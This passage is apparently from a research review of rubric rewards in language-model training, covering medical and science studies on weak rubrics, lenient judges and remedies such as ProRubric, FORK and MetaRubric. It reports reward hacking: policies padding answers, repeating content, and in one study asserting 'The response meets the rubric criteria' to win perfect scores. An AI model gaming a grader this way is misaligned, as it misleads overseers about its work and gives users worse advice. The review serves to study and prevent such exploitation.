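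The overall ratings depend partly on the judges' instructions. The rubric-free prompt instructed them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Judges that gave more weight to thoroughness might have rated the trained policy higher.

A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The science policy trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

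Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policy on HealthBench prompts, where the decline was smaller. The overall rating fell by 0.24, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner. The policy's responses also grew less on these prompts, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters, which may explain the smaller decline. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's more balanced rubrics explain it, but this is less likely because the policy never trained on those rubrics, so they can't have changed its responses.

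### Rubrics mostly reward adding things

One possible reason that higher rubric scores go with worse responses is that the rubrics mostly reward what a response includes and give little weight to avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 RubricHub criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of something, such as medically incorrect statements, carried 8.6%. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are more balanced, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%.

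The imbalance arises because a paediatrician can list the facts that a good answer about fever should contain, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement that an answer might include.

During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add "consult your doctor" to nearly any medical answer without using any details of the case.

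Mahmoud and colleagues then compared responses to the same prompt from different stages of training. Responses that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false barely changed with the presence score (−0.01). This suggests that false claims increased because the responses contained more claims overall.

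Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics to see whether the decline disappeared, and they ran each set-up only once.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) show more directly in *When Rubrics Fail* that rubrics miss harmful additions. They used a language model to plant single errors in otherwise unchanged medical answers, without reference to the rubrics, then scored both versions. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold dosing error made no noticeable difference to the score. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and in 80% of reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the specific fact that was wrong.

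In a related test by Farrow and colleagues, removing the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%, so the missing criteria directly made the judge worse at telling responses apart. Neither experiment trained a policy, so they don't show what a policy would learn from the incomplete reward.

### Cheap criteria that make up for a missed one

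*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum, in which each criterion adds a fixed amount regardless of what else the response gets right. Deciding whether a feverish baby needs emergency care takes medical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while adding a reminder about fluids takes almost none. A policy that gets the decision wrong can therefore make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria.

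The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and evaluated it on two measures. The first, called the rubric score here, is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each prompt. (The paper calls it "rubric coverage", but it measures the response, not what the rubric includes.) The second, appropriateness, is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the responses on both measures. Its agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

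Training the 4B model raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained 4B model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

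The paper also tests the incentive before any training takes place. Its experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed, on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Add correct material that nobody requested | +22.7 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
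| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing an answer shouldn't change its score, so changes of about a point are probably noise. By these figures, an answer that loses its most important advice but names one extra item would score about six points higher.

The weighted sum explains only part of this. The answer loses no points for the unnecessary test because no criterion forbids it, which is a gap in coverage. Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score only slightly, either because the rubrics gave that recommendation little weight or because the judge found enough elsewhere in the answer to pass the criterion.

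### Length, judges and other possible causes

The trained policy's answers were nearly four times as long as the untrained model's, so length is an obvious possible cause. The paper tests it and several others, keeping the weighted sum in each case.

| Medical policy (Qwen3-4B) | Appropriateness | Rubric score | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
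| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| With half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| With more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| With a moderate KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| With a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Cutting the answers by 42% hardly helped. But they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's answers, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the two were the same length.

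Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, which is surprising if the model was neglecting them in favor of criteria that were easier to meet. This may be because critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the total, so most of the reward probably still came from other criteria.

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the original model. The strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning, so the rubric score ended less than two points above the untrained model's.

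Scores fell under every evaluation judge, but by different amounts. Under GPT-5.6-luna, a much harsher judge, they fell from 33.7 to 14.4. They fell by 28 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by only 8 under a judge from the same family as the training judge. A developer who evaluates a policy with a judge closely related to the training judge could therefore miss most of the damage.

The training data doesn't seem to be at fault. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model to imitate RubricHub's sample responses, without a reward, appropriateness rose to 66.3. The model also scored 35.1 on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, higher than with the weighted-sum reward. But its performance fell elsewhere, including by 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam.

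### Groups of criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. A group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it:

reward = (sum of the weights of the groups that hold) / (sum of the weights of all groups)

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. A criterion that describes bad behaviour holds when the response avoids that behaviour.

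Suppose a rubric for advice on a child's fever has eight criteria. "States when to seek emergency care" (weight 5) and "takes the child's age into account" (weight 3) form an urgency group with weight 8. Six minor criteria about home care, each with weight 1, form a home-care group with weight 6. A short response meets only the two urgency criteria. A long response doesn't say when to seek emergency care but meets the other seven criteria.

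| Response | Weighted sum | Grouped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, with both urgency criteria | 8/14 = 0.57 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Long, without emergency care | 9/14 = 0.64 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

The weighted sum favours the long response, while grouping favours the short one.

Grouping also changes how much reward a single criterion adds. In the weighted sum, taking the child's age into account always adds 3/14, or 0.21. In the group, it adds 8/14 if the response also covers emergency care and nothing if it doesn't. If the policy covers emergency care only one time in ten, the average gain is about 0.06, so training only weakly reinforces taking age into account, which is the easier of the two criteria.

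Suppose a third response meets all eight criteria but doesn't mention emergency care until after several pages of advice. It scores 1 under either rule. To handle such cases, ProRubric ends each group's description with a failure clause, which names a flaw that cancels credit for the whole group. If the urgency group's clause is "fails if the advice to seek care is buried", this response's score drops to 0.43.

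A language model writes the groups and failure clauses once, before training. During training, the judge reads each group's description and gives the group a single verdict. Repeating the earlier edits shows what each part does. Grouping the criteria with their wording unchanged cut the reward for naming an item from +7.3 to −0.3. With ProRubric's rewritten groups and failure clauses, the unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2 points.

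After training, the ProRubric policy reached 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on the rubric score. The appropriateness score recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost with the weighted sum but remains far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave 34.9. All-or-nothing groups may not be essential, because a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score did about as well, at 36.7. None of the successful rules gives separate credit for each criterion.

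One reason for the remaining loss is that ProRubric still adds the groups together. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it combined 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups. The group for recognizing the emergency has a weight of 59, so a response that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward. The ProRubric policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the original length. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

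### Weaker effects outside medicine

The paper compares medicine with other domains using four general criteria, including whether the response answers the main request first and avoids needless material. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness, as measured by these criteria, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

The rubric-free judges' preferences were also mixed. Both judges preferred the trained policy almost every time in writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in nearly 99% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%.

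After training, the science responses were more complete but also more repetitive. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked separately for redundancy, at most 1% of the science responses it had preferred passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's responses. The judges seem to disagree about how much repetition is acceptable in a more complete answer, so it isn't clear that training made the science responses worse overall.

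The types of criteria explain some of the differences between domains. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it raised the reward about a third as much as adding real content. In science, it did not raise the reward on average, because many criteria require a derivation. Correct material that nobody requested still raised the reward, so training encouraged the science policy to write more, but not to write empty lists.

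Grouping the criteria without rewriting them also helped less in science, recovering at most 3.2 of the 11.2 lost points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups. On ResearchQA, where many questions call for a broad survey of the literature, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum (61.1 versus 62.9). The cause of the improvement in writing is unclear because the writing reward also gave credit for unrequested material.

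### Rewarding precision as well as completeness

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, take a different approach. A rubric score measures how much of the desired content a response contains, but not how much of the response is worth reading. Their reward, called FORK, adds a measure of precision, the share of the response that is both necessary and correct. (The previous section used "precision" for generated rubrics. Here it describes a response.) The calculation works like this:

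1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence, leaving out headings and greetings.
2. The judge matches each criterion that the response meets to the units that help to meet it.
3. Each matched criterion gives out one credit, divided equally among its units. If three sentences all recommend fluids, each gets a third of a credit.
4. The judge sets a threshold, and units whose total credit reaches it count as necessary.
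5. The judge separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
6. Precision is the number of units that pass both tests, divided by the number of all units.

The reward combines precision (P) with the rubric score (R), where β controls the balance:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a paper on reducing false claims in long answers, uses a rubric of the information an answer should contain as a reward. A policy rewarded only for precision could give one safe sentence and stop, so the rubric score is needed too. The two scores are combined using a weight, β. When β is 1, the result is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A larger β gives more weight to the rubric score.

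In the earlier fever example, Response 1 scored 0.9 even after the policy added an invented medicine dose. Suppose that response has six units, five necessary and correct and one containing the invented dose. Its precision is 5/6, so with β at 1 the reward is 0.87. Without the dose, the reward would be 0.95. FORK can therefore penalize the invention even though no criterion mentions doses, provided the judge recognizes the mistake. But each unit counts equally, so a dangerous dose lowers the reward no more than a harmless error does. In a response with 29 good units and one invented dose, the penalty would be less than 0.02.

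Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with other rewards, using the same base model and medical training data as Mahmoud and colleagues. They evaluated the results with GPT-5.4 and measured win rates with Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free prompt.

| Reward | Rubric score | Precision | Win rate against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
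| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Plus two general criteria, necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics (adds criteria during training) | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

With β at 1.25, FORK matched the weighted sum's rubric score (35.8) and still had a precision of 49.0. The win rate rose from 7.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench and from 38.6% to 61.5% on RubricHub's science prompts. On ResearchQA it rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but the rubric score fell from 64.4 to 58.9, so FORK lost some breadth, as ProRubric did.

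One pair of responses shows what the weighted sum had encouraged. A user asked whether allergies cause coughing and what medicine would help. The FORK policy answered once, while the policy trained on the weighted sum answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and then started again several times, listing the same antihistamines each time.

The ratings for individual qualities show that FORK mostly prevented a decline. Compared with the untrained model, completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 and the overall rating from 4.94 to 5.20. Factual correctness stayed about the same (4.90 before training and 4.81 after). The win rates may overstate FORK's advantage somewhat, because the evaluation prompt emphasizes the same qualities as the reward. However, they were even higher with a different prompt, at 84.8% on the RubricHub medical test.

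### How far the explanations conflict

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the weighted sum as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, but results in its appendix support both explanations. The experimenters added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward (Qwen3-4B, medicine) | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
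| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum plus the new criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus the new criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |

Adding the missing criterion recovers 8.2 of the 28.1 lost points, and grouping the existing criteria recovers 8.9. Doing both, with ProRubric's rewritten groups, recovers 17.1. Combining the two remedies should add much less if they fixed the same problem, so the weighted sum and the missing criterion both seem to contribute to the decline, about equally.

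How much the new criterion contributed is less certain, because it closely resembles what the appropriateness measure checks. The training judge also applied it crudely, mostly penalizing added material. The judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on it, 57% after the experimenters deleted the key sentence, and 82% after they added extra terms from the rubric.

ProRubric changes the rubric's content as well as how scores are aggregated. For example, a failure clause that forbids burying urgent advice adds a requirement that the rubric lacked. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, but the removal was incomplete.

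Ryu and colleagues' comparisons help explain why adding criteria isn't always enough. Adding necessity and correctness to the rubric as two more items in the weighted sum raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%. The win rate reached 44.0% when the judge checked every unit for the same two qualities and the reward combined the resulting precision score with the rubric score through a harmonic mean. The full method, with credits for necessity, reached 68.0%. In the weighted sum, a policy can fail the two general criteria and make up the points on other items, whereas the harmonic mean makes it harder to compensate for low precision. A simple average of precision and rubric score did worse than the harmonic mean because the policy's rubric score fell to 26.2 and high precision made up for it.

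Another way to reduce the reward for easy criteria is to count them only some of the time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignored a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Late in training, this raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3 points on HealthBench's hardest prompts and 7 on ResearchQA. The best score at any point in training changed much less, so the method mainly slows the decline in scores late in training, and stopping at the right time would give much of the same benefit.

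None of these remedies replaces a complete rubric. Grouping and dropout can only work with the criteria that exist. FORK can catch false statements that no criterion mentions, but it makes some omissions from the rubric more harmful, because it treats a unit as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. In the earlier case of the impossible request for database code, the model's rubric had no criterion for saying that the request wasn't feasible. A weighted sum would ignore a sentence that said so, whereas FORK would probably count it as padding and lower the reward.

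## Judges that credit content the response does not contain

Even a complete rubric gives a poor reward if the judge passes responses that don't meet its criteria. This error, called false credit, can give a response that addresses a criterion only superficially the same reward as one that meets it.

In the earlier worked example, Response 4 used plain language but met none of the other three criteria. Suppose it also says "fever can be worrying, so stay alert", and the judge counts this as stating when to seek emergency care, a criterion with weight 5.

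| Response | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with false credit | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.9 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.6 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.34 | 0.4 | −1.26 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.37 | 0.6 | −0.14 |

Response 2 does say when to seek emergency care, but it now ties with Response 4. The false credit also raised the group's mean, which made Response 2's advantage negative. Training would therefore make Response 2 less likely, even though the judge graded it correctly.

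Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give a formula for how much signal is left when a judge errs at random:

remaining signal = 1 − (share of bad responses it passes) − (share of good responses it fails)

If a judge passes 95% of the responses that meet a criterion and 80% of those that don't, the remaining signal is 1 − 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.15. On average, meeting the criterion then adds 15% as much reward as it would under a perfect judge.

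Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Errors a policy can learn to trigger are much worse. In another study, a checker wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that contained the keyword "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Both studies used tasks with answer keys, but a policy could similarly exploit a judge that accepts "stay alert" as emergency advice.

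### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit in the training runs described in the previous section, which used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to pass and asked how many of these passes the three-model panel rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

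Suppose the policy's answer about the fever passed only "uses plain language" at one checkpoint and passes all four criteria at the next. The new credits are for emergency care (weight 5), the child's age (3) and fluids (1). All three panel models reject the first credit, two reject the second, and none rejects the third. Only the first counts as false, because all three models rejected it, so the rate is 5/9 of the newly credited weight, or 56%. The real calculation pools the criteria of 300 test prompts.

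| Run | Exploitation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the new credit was false. The rise in the false share doesn't by itself prove that the policy was learning to exploit the judge, because random errors make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But random errors wouldn't make the training judge's reward keep climbing while the panel's levelled off, as happened in both runs.

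Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion. Their medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The runs also diverged on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the responses with the physicians' rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

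The strong judge's rates are harder to interpret. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, the panel models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally). The strong judge scored 80, so the panel isn't clearly right when the two disagree. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion makes the measure more conservative, but all three could still make the same mistake.

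Yang and colleagues, who proposed rubric dropout, found a similar imbalance using a different reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Late in training without dropout, GPT-4o-mini passed about 40% of the medical criteria and 37% of the science criteria that Claude rejected. The rate of the opposite error, rejecting criteria that Claude passed, never exceeded 3.1%. Dropping about half of the criteria at each training step reduced the rate of false passes to 37% in medicine and just under 30% in science.

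### Three ways a judge gives false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends fluids and describes the signs of dehydration | "Give your child plenty to drink." |
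| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | Tells the parent not to give aspirin | Recommends paracetamol and never mentions aspirin |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C needs urgent medical care | "Fever in young babies can be a concern." |

The first type occurred even though the grading prompt told the judge to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it. Splitting compound criteria would therefore be a safer fix than repeating the instruction. Splitting might also help with some of the second type, since in about half of those cases the response made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification. It wouldn't help where the judge accepted a loose topical match.

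The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of false-credit types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of general limits in how models check rubrics. But GPT-5.4 was also one of the panel models whose rejections defined the errors, and its prompt stated that the judge had been fooled. The categories may therefore partly reflect how GPT-5.4 explains disagreements.

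Human labels support at least the first category. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 single-criterion verdicts about research reports and the logs of coding agents. The highest accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, was 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding logs. The two main errors among frontier models were accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain.

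Those accuracies are high, but the models that wrote the reports and logs were not trained to get high scores from these judges. A judge that is accurate on ordinary responses may be much less accurate on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the judge's errors over hundreds of training steps.

### Credit for saying that the criteria are met

In an extreme case, the policy only claims to have done the work. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained a small model to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then trained it further with rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B. One science prompt asked for the derivation of a probability distribution in statistical physics. The trained policy described the steps of a derivation without carrying them out, stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and concluded, "The response meets the rubric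 criteria." The judge gave this answer a perfect 1.000 and gave 0.648 to a different policy's answer, which contained actual formulas.

By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's responses. Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged responses with the same judge, this time telling it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

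The habit may have started with the larger model. It was told to maximize the rubric score, so some of its answers may have included claims of compliance alongside real content, and the reward then reinforced the claims. Wang and colleagues also tried a warm-up in which the small model wrote its own responses and learned from the larger model's predictions for each next token. After the same reward training, only 1.7% of the responses from this version of the small model were flagged, and regrading lowered its score by 0.005.

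### Credit that survives deletion

A more controlled test is to remove the content that a criterion requires and see whether the judge still passes the response. Fan and Yoon (2026) ran this test in *MetaRubric* because they had found judges giving "vacuous credit", which means passing a criterion when the required content is completely absent. In their example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it.

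For the test, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one without the content the criterion required and one without some generic statements irrelevant to the criterion. The table shows how often a judge that had passed the original also passed each edited version.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
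| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Compared with deleting something irrelevant, deleting the one thing the criterion asked for therefore lowered the pass rate by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The remaining signal in the earlier formula is about 0.11 and 0.25, respectively.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary responses. The test includes only responses that a judge had already passed. They came from policies in training, which may have learned to surround the required content with phrases the judge tends to reward. GPT-5.5 may also have left traces of the content in the responses. Some originals may have lacked the content, but passing those was also false credit.

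Fan and Yoon also report that removing a single false award can reverse the sign of a response's advantage. In the fever example, if the judge wrongly credited Response 3 instead of Response 4 with the emergency-care criterion, Response 3's reward would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 and its advantage from −0.34 to 0.84. Training would then reinforce a response that it should discourage.

### Predicting verdicts without the response

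Judges that credit absent content may not be taking the response into account at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) examined this by trying to predict verdicts from the criterion alone. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged responses from four other models using HealthBench's criteria. Bagaria and colleagues then trained a text classifier on the criteria and verdicts, without showing it any prompt or response.

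The classifier's accuracy on passes and its accuracy on fails averaged 80% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because always predicting the more common verdict can be right nearly 90% of the time. Criteria that the judge marked as failed tended to be longer and to contain more words such as "not" and "fails".

This result doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every response about fever uses plain language, while few give a dose for the child's exact weight, so a classifier could predict many of a perfect judge's verdicts from the criteria alone. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would help separate the two explanations. If it predicted those as well as it predicted the judge's, the difficulty of the criteria would be enough to explain the result.

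Bagaria and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because it holds the criterion fixed. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one response meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge should pass the first and fail the second.

| Verdicts on the pair | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Passed the good response, failed the bad one | 37.7% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |
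| Failed the good response, passed the bad one | 17.8% |

These figures imply that the judge passed 59% of the good responses and 40% of the bad ones. The response affected the verdict, but the remaining signal was only about 0.20. Some of the errors may come from the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the pairs, although Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand. The judge is also about that size, so the result is weak evidence about frontier judges.

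They also reversed the criterion and kept the response the same. The verdict changed as it should in only 17% of cases for one model's responses and 32% for another's. In most of the other cases, the judge failed the response on both the criterion and its opposite, so it was not giving false credit.

In training, a verdict that depends only on the criterion does less harm than one the policy can influence with empty phrases. Such a verdict is the same for every response in the group, so it has no effect on the advantages.

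### Knowing when to stop

Measuring the exploitation rate takes three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. It measures how far the policy's normal behaviour is from its behaviour when it can read the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample 10 responses to each prompt.
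2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses while it can see the rubric. (A log-probability closer to zero means that the model finds the text more likely.)
3. Calculate the same average with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. As training teaches the policy to meet the criteria unprompted, the gap should move towards zero. If it stops shrinking or grows again, further training is probably no longer helping.

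In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's own reward could not be used to find that peak because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. In the medical weak-judge runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have been slightly better than choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. It would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points.

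The gap also can't show whether the rubric is missing something. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have trained the policy to the end. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's responses.

It also assumes that the policy writes good responses when it sees the rubric. That held here, since even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine under the panel with the rubric in its instructions, about twice the highest score the weak-judge policy reached without the rubric. But if a model responds to a visible rubric by claiming to have met it, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' training data, the gap could close because the policy is learning to make the same claims.

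### Requiring evidence

Stopping early limits the damage but does not correct the judge's errors. Fan and Yoon's system, MetaRubric, instead has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present (coverage), and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score.

Suppose a lenient judge gives "stay alert" 0.8 for satisfying the emergency-care criterion. If the judge gives 0 for coverage, because the response names no warning signs, the response earns nothing for that criterion. A response that names the wrong signs might get 1 for coverage but would still earn little, because its satisfaction score should be low.

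MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a counterfactual version that changes one important fact. A question about a feverish six-year-old might become one about a six-week-old, with a rubric that requires urgent medical assessment. A vague reply that suits both children should then fail the criteria that depend on age. But MetaRubric puts the responses to both versions in one group, so if one version is easier, its responses will tend to get higher advantages for that reason alone.

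As a further check, MetaRubric has a small separate model answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, and lowers the reward if that model can't find the relevant facts there. MetaRubric also revises the wording and weights of the criteria between training stages.

The table compares MetaRubric, which uses GRPO for training, to ordinary GRPO and the best of three other training algorithms. PubMedQA has an answer key, while GPT-5.5 graded the accuracy of responses to HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench prompts.

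| Model and test | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

In every row, MetaRubric beats ordinary GRPO, but switching to another algorithm gives at least 70% of the same gain. The scores also measure answer quality, not the amount of false credit.

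Removing the evidence checks lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, about half of its gain over GRPO. This is the most direct sign that requiring evidence helps, but each set-up was trained only once. Fan and Yoon kept the paired prompts in every version they compared, so the contribution of the counterfactuals is unknown. The coverage score also comes from GPT-5.4-mini, the judge that passed 69.8% of responses after deletion. Asking it directly whether the content is present may reduce such errors, but does not guarantee a correct answer.

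In their final evaluation, Wang and colleagues required the judge to quote the text that supported each pass on a content criterion, then checked the quotations against the response. This should catch empty announcements and content that the judge only inferred. It would help less with loose topical matches, because the judge can quote "fever in young babies can be a concern" and still misjudge what it proves. Wang and colleagues required quotations only in evaluation, so their results don't show how a policy would adapt to the requirement during training.

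When a criterion has a definite target, the judge's opinion may not be needed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a model to extract a value from the response and a fixed rule to compare it with the target. For the fever question, the value could be the temperature at which a young baby needs urgent care. The model must extract the value itself, because a judgement such as "the temperature is correct" would bring back the problem of crediting content the response does not contain.

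Simpler fixes are less reliable. When Peng and colleagues told judges to count a criterion as met only if the response satisfied it explicitly and completely, accuracy on the coding logs rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B but fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6, a stronger model. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from one judge helped up to about three to five votes. The remaining errors were mostly ones the judge made every time, which are the errors a policy can learn to exploit.

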